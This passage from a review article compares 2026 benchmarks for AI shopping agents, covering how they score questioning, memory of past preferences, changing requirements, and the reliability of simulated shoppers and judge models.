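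Du and colleagues did not write the same task in both a plain and an implicit version, so some of the drop may have other causes. But the results by type of request also suggest that implicit requirements are harder. Average accuracy was 47% in simple product searches, where the request states the attributes openly, and 35% in tasks that paraphrase the attributes as clues from general knowledge. Some of these clues, such as describing micro USB as a one-way trapezoidal connector, are more like riddles than requests, and few customers would make them.

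Checks on review opinions had the lowest pass rate of the six types, from 33.7% to 67.4% depending on the model. An agent can look up a colour in one catalogue field, but to confirm an opinion it has to guess how customers phrased it, find the relevant reviews and decide whether they support the claim. GPT-5.4 used 13 of its 32 calls for this in the charger task.

The models did slightly worse on tasks that include a review opinion, passing 36.1% of these 95 tasks compared with about 40% of all 662. Simple attributes account for 81.5% of all failed checks because they are by far the most common type. An agent can pass a review task without reading any reviews, since the target product counts as correct however the agent found it.

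### How far accuracy measures questioning

Likewise, an agent that recommends the target passes even if it never asked the shopper anything. Of the 1,838 correct answers, 1,755 (95.5%) matched the target exactly.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked a question in at most 20% of tasks but passed 57.1%, so it passed at least 37% of all tasks without asking. Its accuracy is mainly evidence of good searching. The source tags have the same weakness, because a correct product automatically meets the checks that depend on questions, even if the agent never asked any. Opus met 68.6% of these checks, and about 57 of those percentage points come from tasks it passed outright.

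This is possible because the request often contains enough detail to identify the target. Few chargers can list "2-COIN" as their operating system, and some of the alternatives GPT-5.4 considered lacked the connector the request described. The hidden requirements in that task, a rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection, rule out far fewer products because many chargers have both, so an agent that ignores them still has a good chance of choosing a charger that meets them.

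The tags are more informative about the tasks that an agent finished but failed. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that in these tasks Opus met 57% of the profile checks but only 42% of the checks that depend on questions. This gap is to be expected, since Opus seldom asks questions. GPT-5.4 met 44% of the profile checks and 46% of the question checks. It asked many questions, but they did not help it much, either because they missed the hidden requirements or because it failed to act on the answers.

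Running the benchmark with a shopper who refuses to answer would show directly how much the questions matter to the score. Du and colleagues don't report such a run, but *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports one on everyday tasks in simulated apps, including a version of Amazon. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of tasks when it had all the user's information from the start and 12.8% when the user refused to provide any, so guessing rarely works there. The main score in AppWorld-UL also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question, and a rule in Visa's shopping benchmark similarly denies credit for lucky guesses.

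Another approach is to score an agent's questions separately from its results, as *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does for phone agents. It labels every missing detail as something the agent can infer from the user's history or something it can learn only by asking. Where possible, the correct values for details that require a question differ from the app's defaults, so an agent can't succeed just by leaving a setting alone. Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of these details and still passed 39.3% of the checks on them. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, asked about 44.2% and passed 51.3%. Scoring only the results would have made both models look better at asking than they were.

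Unsupported successes are also common in office tasks. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) gave agents instructions with missing, irrelevant or conflicting information. In 22.7% of the successful results on the easier tasks, the agent had not obtained the information needed to justify its answer.

A shopper who receives the right charger has little reason to mind that the agent didn't ask about the connection. But if the agent doesn't ask on the next purchase either, when the preference may be less common, it could choose the wrong product. EComAgentBench's accuracy is a reasonable measure of how often agents find the right product from a detailed request, but it doesn't measure well whether they know when to ask.

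### Reliability of the shopper and the judge

Du and colleagues used scripted answers so that a missed answer would be the agent's fault and not the result of a simulated shopper's unpredictable replies. In the charger task, however, the script made two errors. It didn't answer the agent's question about micro USB or USB-C because the question contained none of the keywords for the connection, and it revealed the star rating when the agent asked about charging positions.

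Chen and colleagues argue for a compromise between a rigid script and a language model that improvises. Their simulated user is a language model with a fixed list of questions and answers. It checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list, whatever the wording, and puts the answer in its own words. The researchers read 312 of its replies and judged four (1.3%) to be wrong. A model that matches questions by meaning would probably have treated "micro USB or USB-C?" as a question about the connection.

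To audit the judge model, Du and colleagues first looked for cases where it had marked a check as failed even though the agent had found the exact target. They found four, with at most one per agent model. They then looked for products wrongly accepted in GPT-5.4's results, where the judge had accepted 17 products other than the target. They compared all 161 checks for these products with the catalogue and reviews and found that every product met its requirements. In four checks the catalogue was unreliable, for example listing a Canon DSLR camera as "Compact", and the judge had sensibly relied on other evidence.

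Neither part of the audit checks for suitable products that the judge wrongly rejected. Any such mistakes would make the published accuracy too low. They would also inflate the share of correct answers that are exact matches, because the target product counts as correct regardless of the judge's verdict.

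## Shopping Companion and APeB: preferences found in a shopper's history

The profiles in EComAgentBench list what the shopper wants, but real shops seldom have such a list. They have old chats in which a customer mentioned a cat in passing, and logs of what people watched, clicked on and bought. Two benchmarks from 2026 give agents such records. Shopping Companion Bench uses past conversations, and APeB uses logs of real shoppers' behaviour.

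### Preferences in old conversations

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Shopping Companion* at Alibaba's international division, using about 1.3 million products from the online marketplace Lazada. For each task, they chose a target product and had a language model mark a few of its features as wanted and the rest as unimportant. The model then wrote a conversation in which an assistant asks about the features one at a time and the shopper says which matter. The researchers hid this conversation among chats about other topics, such as Italian recipes and birthday plans. A full history averages 56 conversations and is about as long as a novel.

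The shopper has therefore stated every preference, but in an earlier conversation. Once the agent finds the right passage, it has little left to infer.

The new request names only a type of product. In a single-item task, the agent must find one product with, on average, two wanted features. In an add-on task, it must assemble a bundle within a budget, using a voucher that applies above a certain total. Add-on tasks average between five and six wanted features, spread over several products.

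The agent has four tools. One searches the old conversations and returns short snippets, and another opens a whole conversation. A third searches for products and returns up to 50 listings with titles, prices and shops, and the fourth shows a product's detailed attributes.

In the first stage of each episode, the agent lists the preferences it has found and asks the shopper to confirm them. In the second, it looks for products. The simulated shopper gives no feedback on the list in the main test, so the agent has to proceed with the preferences it found.

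An episode succeeds if the agent recommends the right number of products, each product fits the request and has every feature the shopper wants, and any bundle stays within budget. A judge model decides this and is instructed to answer "no" when a feature is missing or unclear. Products other than the target can also pass.

### The lizard-repellent task

In one published task, the whole request is "lizard repellent". In an earlier conversation, the shopper explained that they have a toddler and a curious cat and live in a ground-floor flat where small lizards appear at night. They want something eco-friendly and odourless that needs no attention once in place.

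GPT-5 uses these preferences well at first. It searches for an eco-friendly, pet-safe, low-odour repellent and gets 50 results. A few steps later it opens one product, whose listed features are "With Lights", "Portable" and "Eco-Friendly". It then recommends it as an ultrasonic plug-in device that is 100% safe for humans and pets.

The attributes on the page don't confirm the ultrasound or the safety claim. GPT-5 had inferred both from the product's title in the search results. The device may well be harmless, but a parent would be relying on the seller's title while believing that the agent had checked the claims.

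### One item or several

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, half of each type, and the researchers kept 200 for testing. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Single item | Add-on deal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 | 54 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 24 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 75 | 14 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 | 24 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 6 | 25.0 |

GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 find single products about equally well, but GPT-5 is far ahead on bundles. Some of that lead comes from the two-stage procedure. When GPT-5 had to find preferences and products in a single stage, its success on bundles fell to 32%, while its single-item result hardly changed.

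Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the relevant conversations so that it didn't have to search for them. It succeeded in 85% of single-item tasks and 73% of add-on tasks, which narrowed the gap between the two from 21 points to 12. This suggests that more than half of the extra difficulty of add-on tasks comes from combining products and prices, and the rest from finding more preferences.

The scores depend somewhat on the judge. GPT-5's average ranged from 58.5% to 66.5% across five judge models, though all five ranked it first among the four agents they graded. Human reviewers agreed with the main judge on about 95% of the 200 results they checked.

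### Too little checking

The researchers had a language model sort 69 failed GPT-5 episodes by cause. Just over half of the failures came from insufficient checking. In 39% of the episodes, GPT-5 had not verified a product attribute, as in the lizard-repellent task. In another 16%, it had bundled products from different shops, which made the voucher invalid.

In one of the bundle tasks, the shopper asks for a notebook, cereal and whiskey, with a budget of $21 and a voucher for 50% off totals above $22. GPT-5 finds all three for $29.19, calculates a discounted price of $14.60 and recommends them. But the items come from three shops, and the voucher works in only one shop. GPT-5 could have seen from the search results that the shops were different, but the request as printed in the paper doesn't mention the voucher's restriction. The task itself may therefore have caused at least some of these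 failures.

The model classified only 10% of failures as "preference hallucination", in which the agent treats a snippet as a settled preference without opening the conversation it came from. In a task involving baby shoes, GPT-5 read fragments such as "Hook and Loop would be wanted" and immediately added them to its list. Agents in ShopSimulator similarly read too much into profiles, but here the agent could have checked the context with one more tool call.

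Memory probably matters more than that 10% suggests. Giving GPT-5 the right conversations raised its average success from 64.5% to 79%, which cut its failures by about two-fifths. The list of causes has no category for preferences the agent never found, so the model may have put some of those failures in other categories. Hints from the simulated shopper helped less. Success rose to 68.5% when the shopper said only that something was missing or wrong, and to 70% when the shopper named the features.

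### Rewards for individual tool calls

An agent in training that gets a score only at the end of a long episode can't easily tell which of its actions helped. Yu and colleagues therefore added a reward for each tool call:

$$
r = \frac{\text{relevant results returned}}{\text{all results returned}}
$$

A result from a memory tool is relevant if it comes from the conversation containing the preferences, while a result from a product tool normally has to be the target product. If a memory search returns five passages and two come from the right conversation, the call earns 0.4. Opening the target's page on its own earns 1, and opening it together with three other products earns 0.25. The training program averages these values over the episode and adds the average to the scores for the final answer and for correct formatting.

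The researchers tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that succeeded in 25% of tasks before training. Imitating successful GPT-4.1 episodes raised this to 51.5%, and reinforcement learning without the tool rewards raised it to 59.5%. With the tool rewards it reached 63.5%, one percentage point below GPT-5. The trained model did better than GPT-5 on single items (84% against 75%) but worse on bundles (43% against 54%).

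Most of the improvement came before the tool rewards were added. They raised the success rate by four percentage points, or eight more successes in 200 tasks, which could partly be luck. The agent also made slightly fewer tool calls, averaging 8.5 per episode instead of 9.2.

Yu and colleagues don't report what kinds of error remained after training, so it is unclear whether the agent learned to check products more carefully. The reward might discourage some useful checking, since opening an alternative to compare it with the target lowers the average.

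### Real shoppers in APeB

Shoppers in *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) never state a preference for the agent's benefit. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, took 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform where people mostly watch short videos and livestreams but can also buy things. Each session comes with up to 60 days of earlier activity, averaging 82 interactions with products, such as views, likes and purchases, and 105 with videos or livestreams.

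A session was included only if the shopper had clearly compared products, which meant searching at least twice, viewing at least nine other products in the same category as the one they bought, and buying within 30 minutes of the first search. Only very active users qualified, with at least five interactions on each of the preceding 30 days, so the results may not apply to occasional customers.

For each session, the researchers keep two of the shopper's own searches. The "intent" query is the earliest one that fits the eventual purchase and is often vague. The "refined" query is the last explicit one before the purchase. One shopper might start with "campus ootd" (outfit of the day) and end with "oversized long-sleeve".

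The agent receives one of these queries, some or all of the shopper's history, and the products the shopper viewed, about 14 on average. It ranks its top five. The right answer is the product the shopper bought. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which the agent ranks that product first, and Hit@5 is the share in which that product is in the top five. Random guessing would give a Hit@1 of about 7% and a Hit@5 of about 35%.

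The agent can't ask the shopper anything, so APeB tests only one part of a shopping agent's work.

### Vague and explicit searches

The table gives Hit@1 in per cent. UniSAR is a conventional recommendation model that the researchers trained on the platform's earlier searches and purchases.

| Method | Vague query | Explicit query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no history | 23.8 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with history | 25.6 | 37.4 |
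| GPT-5.2, with history and search tools | 26.2 | 43.3 |
| UniSAR, no history | 14.1 | 18.3 |
| UniSAR, with history | 25.9 | 29.2 |

Language models clearly outperform UniSAR on explicit queries but not on vague ones. Search tools add six points for explicit queries and almost nothing for vague ones. The newer GPT-5.5 performs about the same as GPT-5.2 on both.

An explicit query also contains information the shopper didn't have at the start. By the last search, they have usually looked at several of the candidates and may be describing one they have nearly chosen. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects more than the agent's ability to interpret vague wording.

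The choice of candidates affects accuracy even more than the query does. Given a vague query, GPT-5.2 identified the purchased product 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were random products from the rest of the dataset, but 25.6% of the time when they were products the shopper had considered. Most of its success in the easier test comes from simply recognising which product fits the search.

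No agent could get close to 100% on the harder test. When people attempted 100 of the cases, they ranked the purchased item first in 34% with the vague query and 40% with the explicit one, compared with 25% and 38% for GPT-5.2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a purchase also depends on what the platform displayed and what was in stock. If a shopper bought the second-best shampoo because the best one had sold out, an agent that sensibly recommended the best one would be marked wrong.

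Using a shopper's history to rewrite a vague query can help a little. Across eight models, it raised Hit@1 for such queries by an average of 1.7 points. In one example, a shopper searched for "cloves, rosemary for haircare", and agents that took this literally recommended raw cloves and rosemary. GPT-4.1 used the shopper's history to rewrite the query as "rosemary hair growth oil", the kind of product the shopper later bought.

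In *MemRerank*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similarly small gains from real Amazon purchase histories. They gave 100 points for ranking the purchased product first, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on, down to tenth place. The average score was 6.7 without the history, 7.2 with the raw history and 8.0 with a short summary from a model trained for that purpose. For beauty products, the raw history didn't help. All the scores are low partly because the initial search found the purchased product in only about a third of cases.

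### ShopperBench and the shopper's type

A history can also suggest a general style of shopping, such as always looking for the cheapest option. *ShopperBench*, by Ling, Yuan and colleagues at Amazon (2026), gives each of its 240 WebShop-based tasks a persona, such as "Price-Conscious Planner" or "Urgent Task Finisher", so the agent doesn't have to infer the style. A judge model then grades whether the agent's whole path, from its searches to its final choice, fits the persona.

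Ling and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. One received no persona, one received a persona description, and one received the description and rules for acting on it. Their "persona fidelity" scores were 0.719, 0.758 and 0.762, and their task success rates were 64.0%, 62.4% and 63.1%. Ling and colleagues see a trade-off between fidelity and success, but the differences in success are too small to show one with 240 tasks. The agent without a persona probably scored so high on fidelity because the simulated shopper it talked to already behaved in line with the persona.

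Some of the behaviour the judge rewards is good service, such as avoiding overpriced goods for a price-conscious shopper. But Ling and colleagues also suggest that an agent serving an "explorer" should search more broadly, which is closer to acting like the customer. Someone who enjoys browsing doesn't necessarily need an assistant that browses the same way.

The instructions for the agent with a persona description make this problem worse. They rank persona preferences above the user's stated preferences and let the agent exceed a quality-focused shopper's budget by 20%. If the runner looking for shoes under €120 had that label, the agent could offer a €144 pair and still fit the persona. The fidelity score therefore seems to measure adherence to the persona at least as much as usefulness to the shopper, and the paper doesn't compare the judge's grades with real shoppers' opinions.

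### Memory, luck and popular defaults

The three benchmarks use different kinds of evidence for a preference. Suppose the runner has wide feet. In Shopping Companion Bench, the runner would have said so in an old chat. In APeB, the agent might see two earlier purchases of wide shoes and have to work out that they were not gifts. In ShopperBench, the researchers would label the runner "Comfort-Focused Evaluator", which doesn't imply a wide fit.

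| Benchmark | Evidence of a preference | Result with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Companion Bench | Statement in an old conversation | No run without it |
| APeB | Past views, purchases and videos | Hit@1 of 25.6% with, 23.8% without (GPT-5.2, vague query) |
| ShopperBench | Persona chosen by the researchers | Fidelity of 0.758 with, 0.719 without |

An agent that recommends a wide shoe may have remembered that the runner has wide feet, guessed, or picked a popular model that happens to be wide. Shopping Companion Bench partly deals with this by scoring the agent's list of preferences separately from its recommendation. But without a run that leaves out the conversations, we can't tell how many of the recommendations would have been right anyway. For example, an agent could pick an odourless lizard repellent by chance, since many are presumably odourless.

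*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities more clearly, using tasks in an online shop, a discussion forum and a map service. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 7.7% of tasks with no information about the user, which is roughly what guessing achieves. It succeeded in 15.6% with preferences inferred from records of past sessions, 68.3% with the user's full profile, and 82.9% when told the one preference that mattered. The result for inferred preferences is low partly because a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, inferred them from only two past sessions. People who read the records identified the right preference 86% of the time.

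Removing the history can overstate how much it helps if the model learned to depend on it. UniSAR's score on vague queries nearly doubles with a history, but that may be because it performs badly without one. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a model that sorts news articles into categories. Hiding the user's history from the trained model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, but with the history it was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained without histories.

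Yang and colleagues also tried giving the model another user's history, in a simpler version of their test where it chooses between the purchased product and one alternative. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 83.1% of the time with the shopper's own history, 68.1% with another user's and 70.8% with none. This is better evidence that histories are useful than the small gain in Hit@1. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because a hit requires the model to pick the purchased product over every alternative, and the prompt in the main test gave only the products' titles and prices.

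But the swap doesn't show that the model learned the shopper's personal taste. Another user's history may contain no haircare products, which would make it less useful even if both shoppers had the same taste. In the news test, a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, a similar user's by 3.6, and a history assembled from other people's articles on matching topics by 0.9. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the topics. Ruling out the same explanation in APeB would require swapping histories between people who shop for the same kinds of things.

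Shopping tests also need to check how often the most popular choice is correct. In the news test, always guessing the most common category was right 47.6% of the time. None of the three shopping papers reports a comparable score for an agent that always recommends the best-selling product that fits the request. Researchers could also choose tasks in which the shopper wants something unusual, much as iPrefBench uses settings that differ from an app's defaults. For example, the shopper could be a runner with wide feet, whom the best-selling shoe probably wouldn't fit.

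## RealWorldShop: judging the whole conversation

In the benchmarks described so far, the shopper's requirements stay the same from the first message to the last. Real shoppers often change their minds once they see what is on offer. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), Yang, Mao and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com built a test around such changes. (APeB comes from a different team, although its first author is also called Yang.)

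The grading is different too. A judge model scores every reply, then the whole conversation, and finally the outcome. Separate scores can reveal when an agent answers each message sensibly but loses track of something the shopper mentioned ten messages ago.

### How an episode unfolds

The catalogue is a fixed copy of 3.28 million products from a large shopping platform. RealWorldShop also uses about 1,200 generated shopping scenarios, such as replacing a broken part or equipping a small kitchen, and more than 2,000 generated shopper profiles. The agent sees only the part of a profile that covers the shopper's background and broad preferences. It has to learn the rest, including the requirements for this purchase, by talking to the shopper. Each episode also has a plan for when the shopper will reveal a requirement, change one or reject a suggestion.

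In one published profile, a father wants better lighting in his child's study for reading and drawing, and his first message contains little more than that. If the agent asks about installation, he says the hole in the ceiling is 75 mm wide and he can't recut it. If it asks about quality or budget, he says he cares most about low glare and accurate colours, and wants to spend most of the money on the lights. He also needs drawing tools and household supplies, but they can wait. He is sceptical and impatient.

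Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 model plays the shopper. Each of its messages carries out one of eight actions: giving information, narrowing a requirement, changing a requirement, overriding a long-standing preference, rejecting a product, asking for a comparison, accepting, or leaving. The simulation chooses the action before it writes the message, which is meant to keep the shopper to its plan.

An episode ends when the shopper and the agent reach a purchase decision that the catalogue supports, when the shopper leaves without one, or when the agent uses up its limit of 30 replies. Conversations with human shoppers tend to be much shorter than that limit allows. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of people talking to clothing recommenders, most conversations ended within three turns. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people using Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus sent an average of 1.9 messages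 per session.

### What the judge looks for

RealWorldShop has no target product, so a program can't grade a purchase by comparing it with a right answer. Instead, GPT-5.5 acts as the judge. It reads the conversation, the agent's tool calls and the full profile, including the part the agent couldn't see, then gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight dimensions. The last two columns show the results for GPT-5 and the average for the seven general models tested.

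| Level | Dimension | What the judge asks | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Need understanding | Did the agent grasp the current request and any change in it? | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Reply | Recommendation accuracy | Do the products fit the known requirements and the catalogue? | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| Reply | Rationale quality | Are the reasons specific and useful? | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| Session | Clarification | Did the agent ask for key missing facts before recommending? | 1.68 | 1.37 |
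| Session | State tracking | Did it remember earlier requirements and rejected products? | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| Session | Constraint updating | Did it change course when the shopper changed a requirement? | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Session | Decision pacing | Did it ask, search and recommend at the right moments? | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Session | Personalisation | Do the final recommendations fit this shopper? | 1.08 | 0.59 |

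The reply score averages the first three dimensions, excluding the two about recommendations when a reply recommends nothing. The session score averages the other five. The judge also labels the outcome a success, a partial success or a failure, and rates from 0 to 3 how firmly the conversation reached a decision.

The two levels overlap somewhat. In one conversation about the study lights, the agent suggests a spotlight that needs an 85 mm hole. The father objects that his hole is 75 mm. The agent says it understands, then recommends the same spotlight because it is brighter. That should lower its scores for both constraint updating and the accuracy of that one reply.

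To check the judge, three people graded 150 episodes using the same criteria. The judge's grades matched their combined grades exactly in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the dimension. Agreement was 97% on whether the episode succeeded and 89% on pacing. When the judge graded conversations three times, 2% to 4% of its labels changed. GPT-5.5 therefore applies the criteria much as people do, but this doesn't show that the criteria capture what shoppers care about. The paper reports no ratings from real customers.

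### Reply scores and session scores

Yang and colleagues ran every model on the same episodes five times and averaged the results.

| Model | Reply score | Session score | Success | Shopper left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 71% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 67% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 56% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.01 | 0.70 | 55% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 53% | 31% |
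| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.56 | 38% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.70 | 38% | 35% |

All seven models have a lower session score than reply score. Yang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents are better at answering a message than at managing a conversation. I think the gap alone is weak evidence for that, because the two scores average different dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the smallest gap, yet it ties for the lowest success rate.

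The scores on individual dimensions support the conclusion better. The models averaged 1.37 for clarification and slightly less for understanding the current request, but between 0.59 and 0.78 on the other four session dimensions. They asked reasonable questions and then used the answers poorly. Their individual recommendations also earned less than half the available points for accuracy.

GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of episodes, and the shopper left in another 10%. In most of the remaining 19%, the shopper presumably stayed but didn't get a fully satisfactory result. The paper doesn't report how many of these episodes reached the 30-reply limit.

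Five methods designed for recommendation or sales, each using DeepSeek-V3.2, had an average success rate of 60%, slightly above the model's 56% without them. The best method, AFL, reached 62%. In AFL, a recommending agent learns from a simulated user's feedback.

Kimi-K2.6 came second in a test in which it also played the shopper. It might respond more warmly to replies written in its own style, or understand them better. The researchers checked Kimi's performance as the shopper on 200 profiles and gave it 93% for staying faithful to the profile and 95% for carrying out the intended actions, but neither figure shows whether it treated all the agents alike. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a simulated user to favour one agent shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing methods for checking simulated users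 failed to detect the favouritism.

GPT-5.5 graded GPT-5, so the judge might also favour models from its own family. One way to check is to rerun the test with different models as the user and the judge, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) does for three models in multi-turn tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first whichever model played the two roles. GPT-5.4 came last when Claude played both and second when GPT-5.4 did. Yang and colleagues don't report rerunning their test this way, so the four-point difference between GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.6 could easily change with another shopper and judge.

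### Why shoppers left

State tracking scores differed most between the conversations shoppers abandoned and the rest, averaging 0.23 when the shopper left and 0.98 when the shopper stayed. Clarification scores differed much less, at 1.25 and 1.43. In the abandoned conversations, the agents asked clarifying questions nearly as well, but they forgot or ignored what shoppers told them.

Answering a question takes the shopper time, and the agent wastes that time if it recommends the 85 mm spotlight anyway. On this evidence, developers would gain more from making agents use the answers than from making them ask more questions. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in AppWorld-UL, where an agent would get a helpful answer from the user and then violate a requirement from the original request.

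Shoppers abandoned weaker models more often, so those models account for a larger share of the abandoned conversations. This can't explain most of the drop, because even the weakest model averaged 0.58 for state tracking over all its conversations.

A more serious problem is that the test partly builds in the link between forgetting and leaving. Kimi's instructions allow an impatient shopper to leave after repeated failures. The judge is also told why the conversation ended, which may lead it to grade an agent's memory more harshly if the shopper walked out. Hiding the ending from the judge would be a simple way to check this.

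Outside a simulation, it is often hard to tell whether someone has given up. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 cases of people asking an AI for help with a purchase. In 49 of them, the person sent no relevant message afterwards. They may have bought something, lost interest or gone elsewhere. One person rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and location, but nothing in the conversation indicates that they cancelled the trip.

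In RealWorldShop, shoppers who were impatient, sceptical or focused on efficiency left in 27% to 32% of conversations, compared with 12% to 19% for more tolerant shoppers. Session scores with these demanding shoppers were also low, between 0.63 and 0.70. The design explains part of the difference, since impatient shoppers leave sooner by definition and the judge marks an agent down for asking them too many questions. The same questions could therefore earn a lower score with an impatient shopper than with a tolerant one, which seems fair because a good shop assistant would also be brief with a customer in a hurry.

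### When the shopper changes a requirement

The models did best when the shopper wanted one clearly described item, succeeding in 72% of those episodes. When the shopper was vague about the item, success fell to 57%.

It was lower still, at 48%, when the shopper changed part of a bundle and the agent had to replan it. A single change can affect several products. If the runner from the earlier example switches from trail shoes to sandals, the agent should also reconsider the socks and insoles it picked. In these episodes the models scored 0.64 for constraint updating and 0.50 for pacing.

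Agents also lose track of which items are urgent. In another published conversation, a shopkeeper says a display fridge, drinks and a trolley are essential for opening day and decorations can wait, but the agent recommends starting with decorative shelves and wall art.

Researchers have found similar problems outside shopping. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models' performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the user revealed the request over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to make assumptions early and stick to them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also had users revise or redirect their requests, and again found large drops in performance.

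These conversations are longer as well as more changeable, and the length alone could lower scores. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Minds*, using tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries. The average score was 0.778 out of 1 when the model received the final request in a single message, and 0.734 when the same request was followed by messages that changed nothing. The score dropped to 0.469 when the model had to work out the request from a conversation full of additions, replacements and withdrawals. Extra messages therefore explain only a small part of the loss.

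The models tested in RealWorldShop are fairly old by late 2026, but newer ones still have trouble with changing goals. In *DynaRev* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues revised the user's instructions while agents worked on websites. GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement in 28% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 37% and the best of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 43%. When the user only added requirements and never replaced any, giving them gradually helped about as often as it hurt.

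DynaRev also shows that judging only an agent's next step after a revision reveals little about whether the user eventually gets what they want. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied an average of 68% of the revised requirements when it responded appropriately straight after a revision, and 63% when it didn't.

### A record, a controller and guards

Yang and colleagues then built RealShop_Agent, a program that controls how a language model handles the conversation. It has four parts, and the study lights example shows how they are meant to work together.

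The first part keeps a written record of the shopper's requirements, rejected products and confirmed choices. When the father mentions the 75 mm hole, the program adds that size as a firm requirement and marks the 85 mm spotlight as out of date. The second part, the controller, decides whether to ask, search, verify, compare, recommend or confirm next, and here it should choose a new search.

The third part searches the catalogue and returns product records, which the agent compares with the current requirements. The last part is a set of guards that check the agent's work before the shopper sees it. One limits repeated searches, and another blocks recommendations based on rejected products or old requirements, such as the 85 mm spotlight.

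A third guard removes product claims that the catalogue doesn't support. In one failed conversation without these controls, a parent asked whether a digital piano would connect to an old speaker with a 6.35 mm cable. The agent said yes without looking up the piano's sockets, reasoning that most digital pianos support external speakers.

The researchers also trained the underlying model, Qwen3.5-27B, first by imitation on 10,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning on 1,500 shopping prompts, none of which came from the test episodes. The table shows the success rate with and without training and control.

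| Qwen3.5-27B | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 71% |
| Trained | 65% | 82% |

Control added 16 points to the untrained model and 17 to the trained one, so the gains from control and training seem largely independent. With control alone, this fairly small model matched GPT-5's success rate.

The comparison is also better evidence about asking and remembering than the abandoned conversations are. Adding control to the untrained model barely changed its clarification score, from 1.49 to 1.51, but state tracking rose from 0.58 to 1.08 and constraint updating from 0.57 to 1.19. The agent succeeded much more often without asking noticeably better questions. Better memory may not be the whole explanation, because its recommendations also became more accurate, rising from 0.83 to 1.24.

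The full system did well on the cases that had been hardest. It succeeded in 83% of cases where the shopper changed a requirement, compared with 55% for the untrained model, and in 80% of cases where a bundle needed replanning, compared with 54%. Impatient shoppers left in 10% of conversations, compared with 34% for the untrained model.

Each part's contribution is harder to determine. Removing any one of the four from the full system lowered success by 14 to 21 points, although all four together had added only 17. Without the record, the agent succeeded in 61% of episodes, less than the trained model with no control. The model was trained with the catalogue tools and guards in place, so removing a part may disrupt its behaviour for reasons that have little to do with how useful that part is.

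### Whether the remedy would work elsewhere

The researchers designed RealShop_Agent to correct the failures they had found in RealWorldShop, and they tested it only there. The judge is instructed to mark an agent down for recommending before it has asked about essentials, keeping outdated products and making unsupported claims, the same three faults that RealShop_Agent's controller and guards are designed to prevent. These faults are worth fixing, but an agent built around the marking scheme has an advantage over agents that weren't.

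Bias towards one model family is less likely to explain the gains, since every version of the agent used Qwen and faced the same shopper and judge. But because every version used the same base model, the results don't show how much a stronger one would benefit. GPT-5 may have less to gain, since it scored 1.23 for state tracking without any of these controls, higher than the untrained Qwen model scored with them.

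Two of the studies from outside shopping also gave the model a clearer account of what the user currently wants, with smaller gains. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang and colleagues added a program that lists the active requirements and deletes those the user has withdrawn. This raised the average score of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 the model scored when given a single complete request. An accurate list is evidently not enough if the old requirements remain in the conversation and can still mislead the model.

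Asking the model for a recap is simpler and may work nearly as well as the full program. In the same study, the two approaches gave statistically indistinguishable results with a similar amount of computing. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues combined all the user's instructions into one updated request after each revision. The average share of requirements met rose from 65% to 72%, and the agent needed fewer steps. Also restarting the browser removed the benefit, because the agent lost the progress it had made.

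Yang and colleagues didn't compare their four-part system with a simple recap. They could also test the system on EComAgentBench, where success depends on the recommended product, not on how well the agent managed the conversation. Gains there would be much stronger evidence that keeping track of a conversation leads to better purchases.

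## AcCoRD and CoShop: shoppers who change or form their preferences

The shoppers in RealWorldShop change their requirements partway through a conversation, but they always know what they currently want. Real shoppers often don't know what they want. For example, someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (how deep the tread on the sole is), so they can't tell the agent which depth they prefer.

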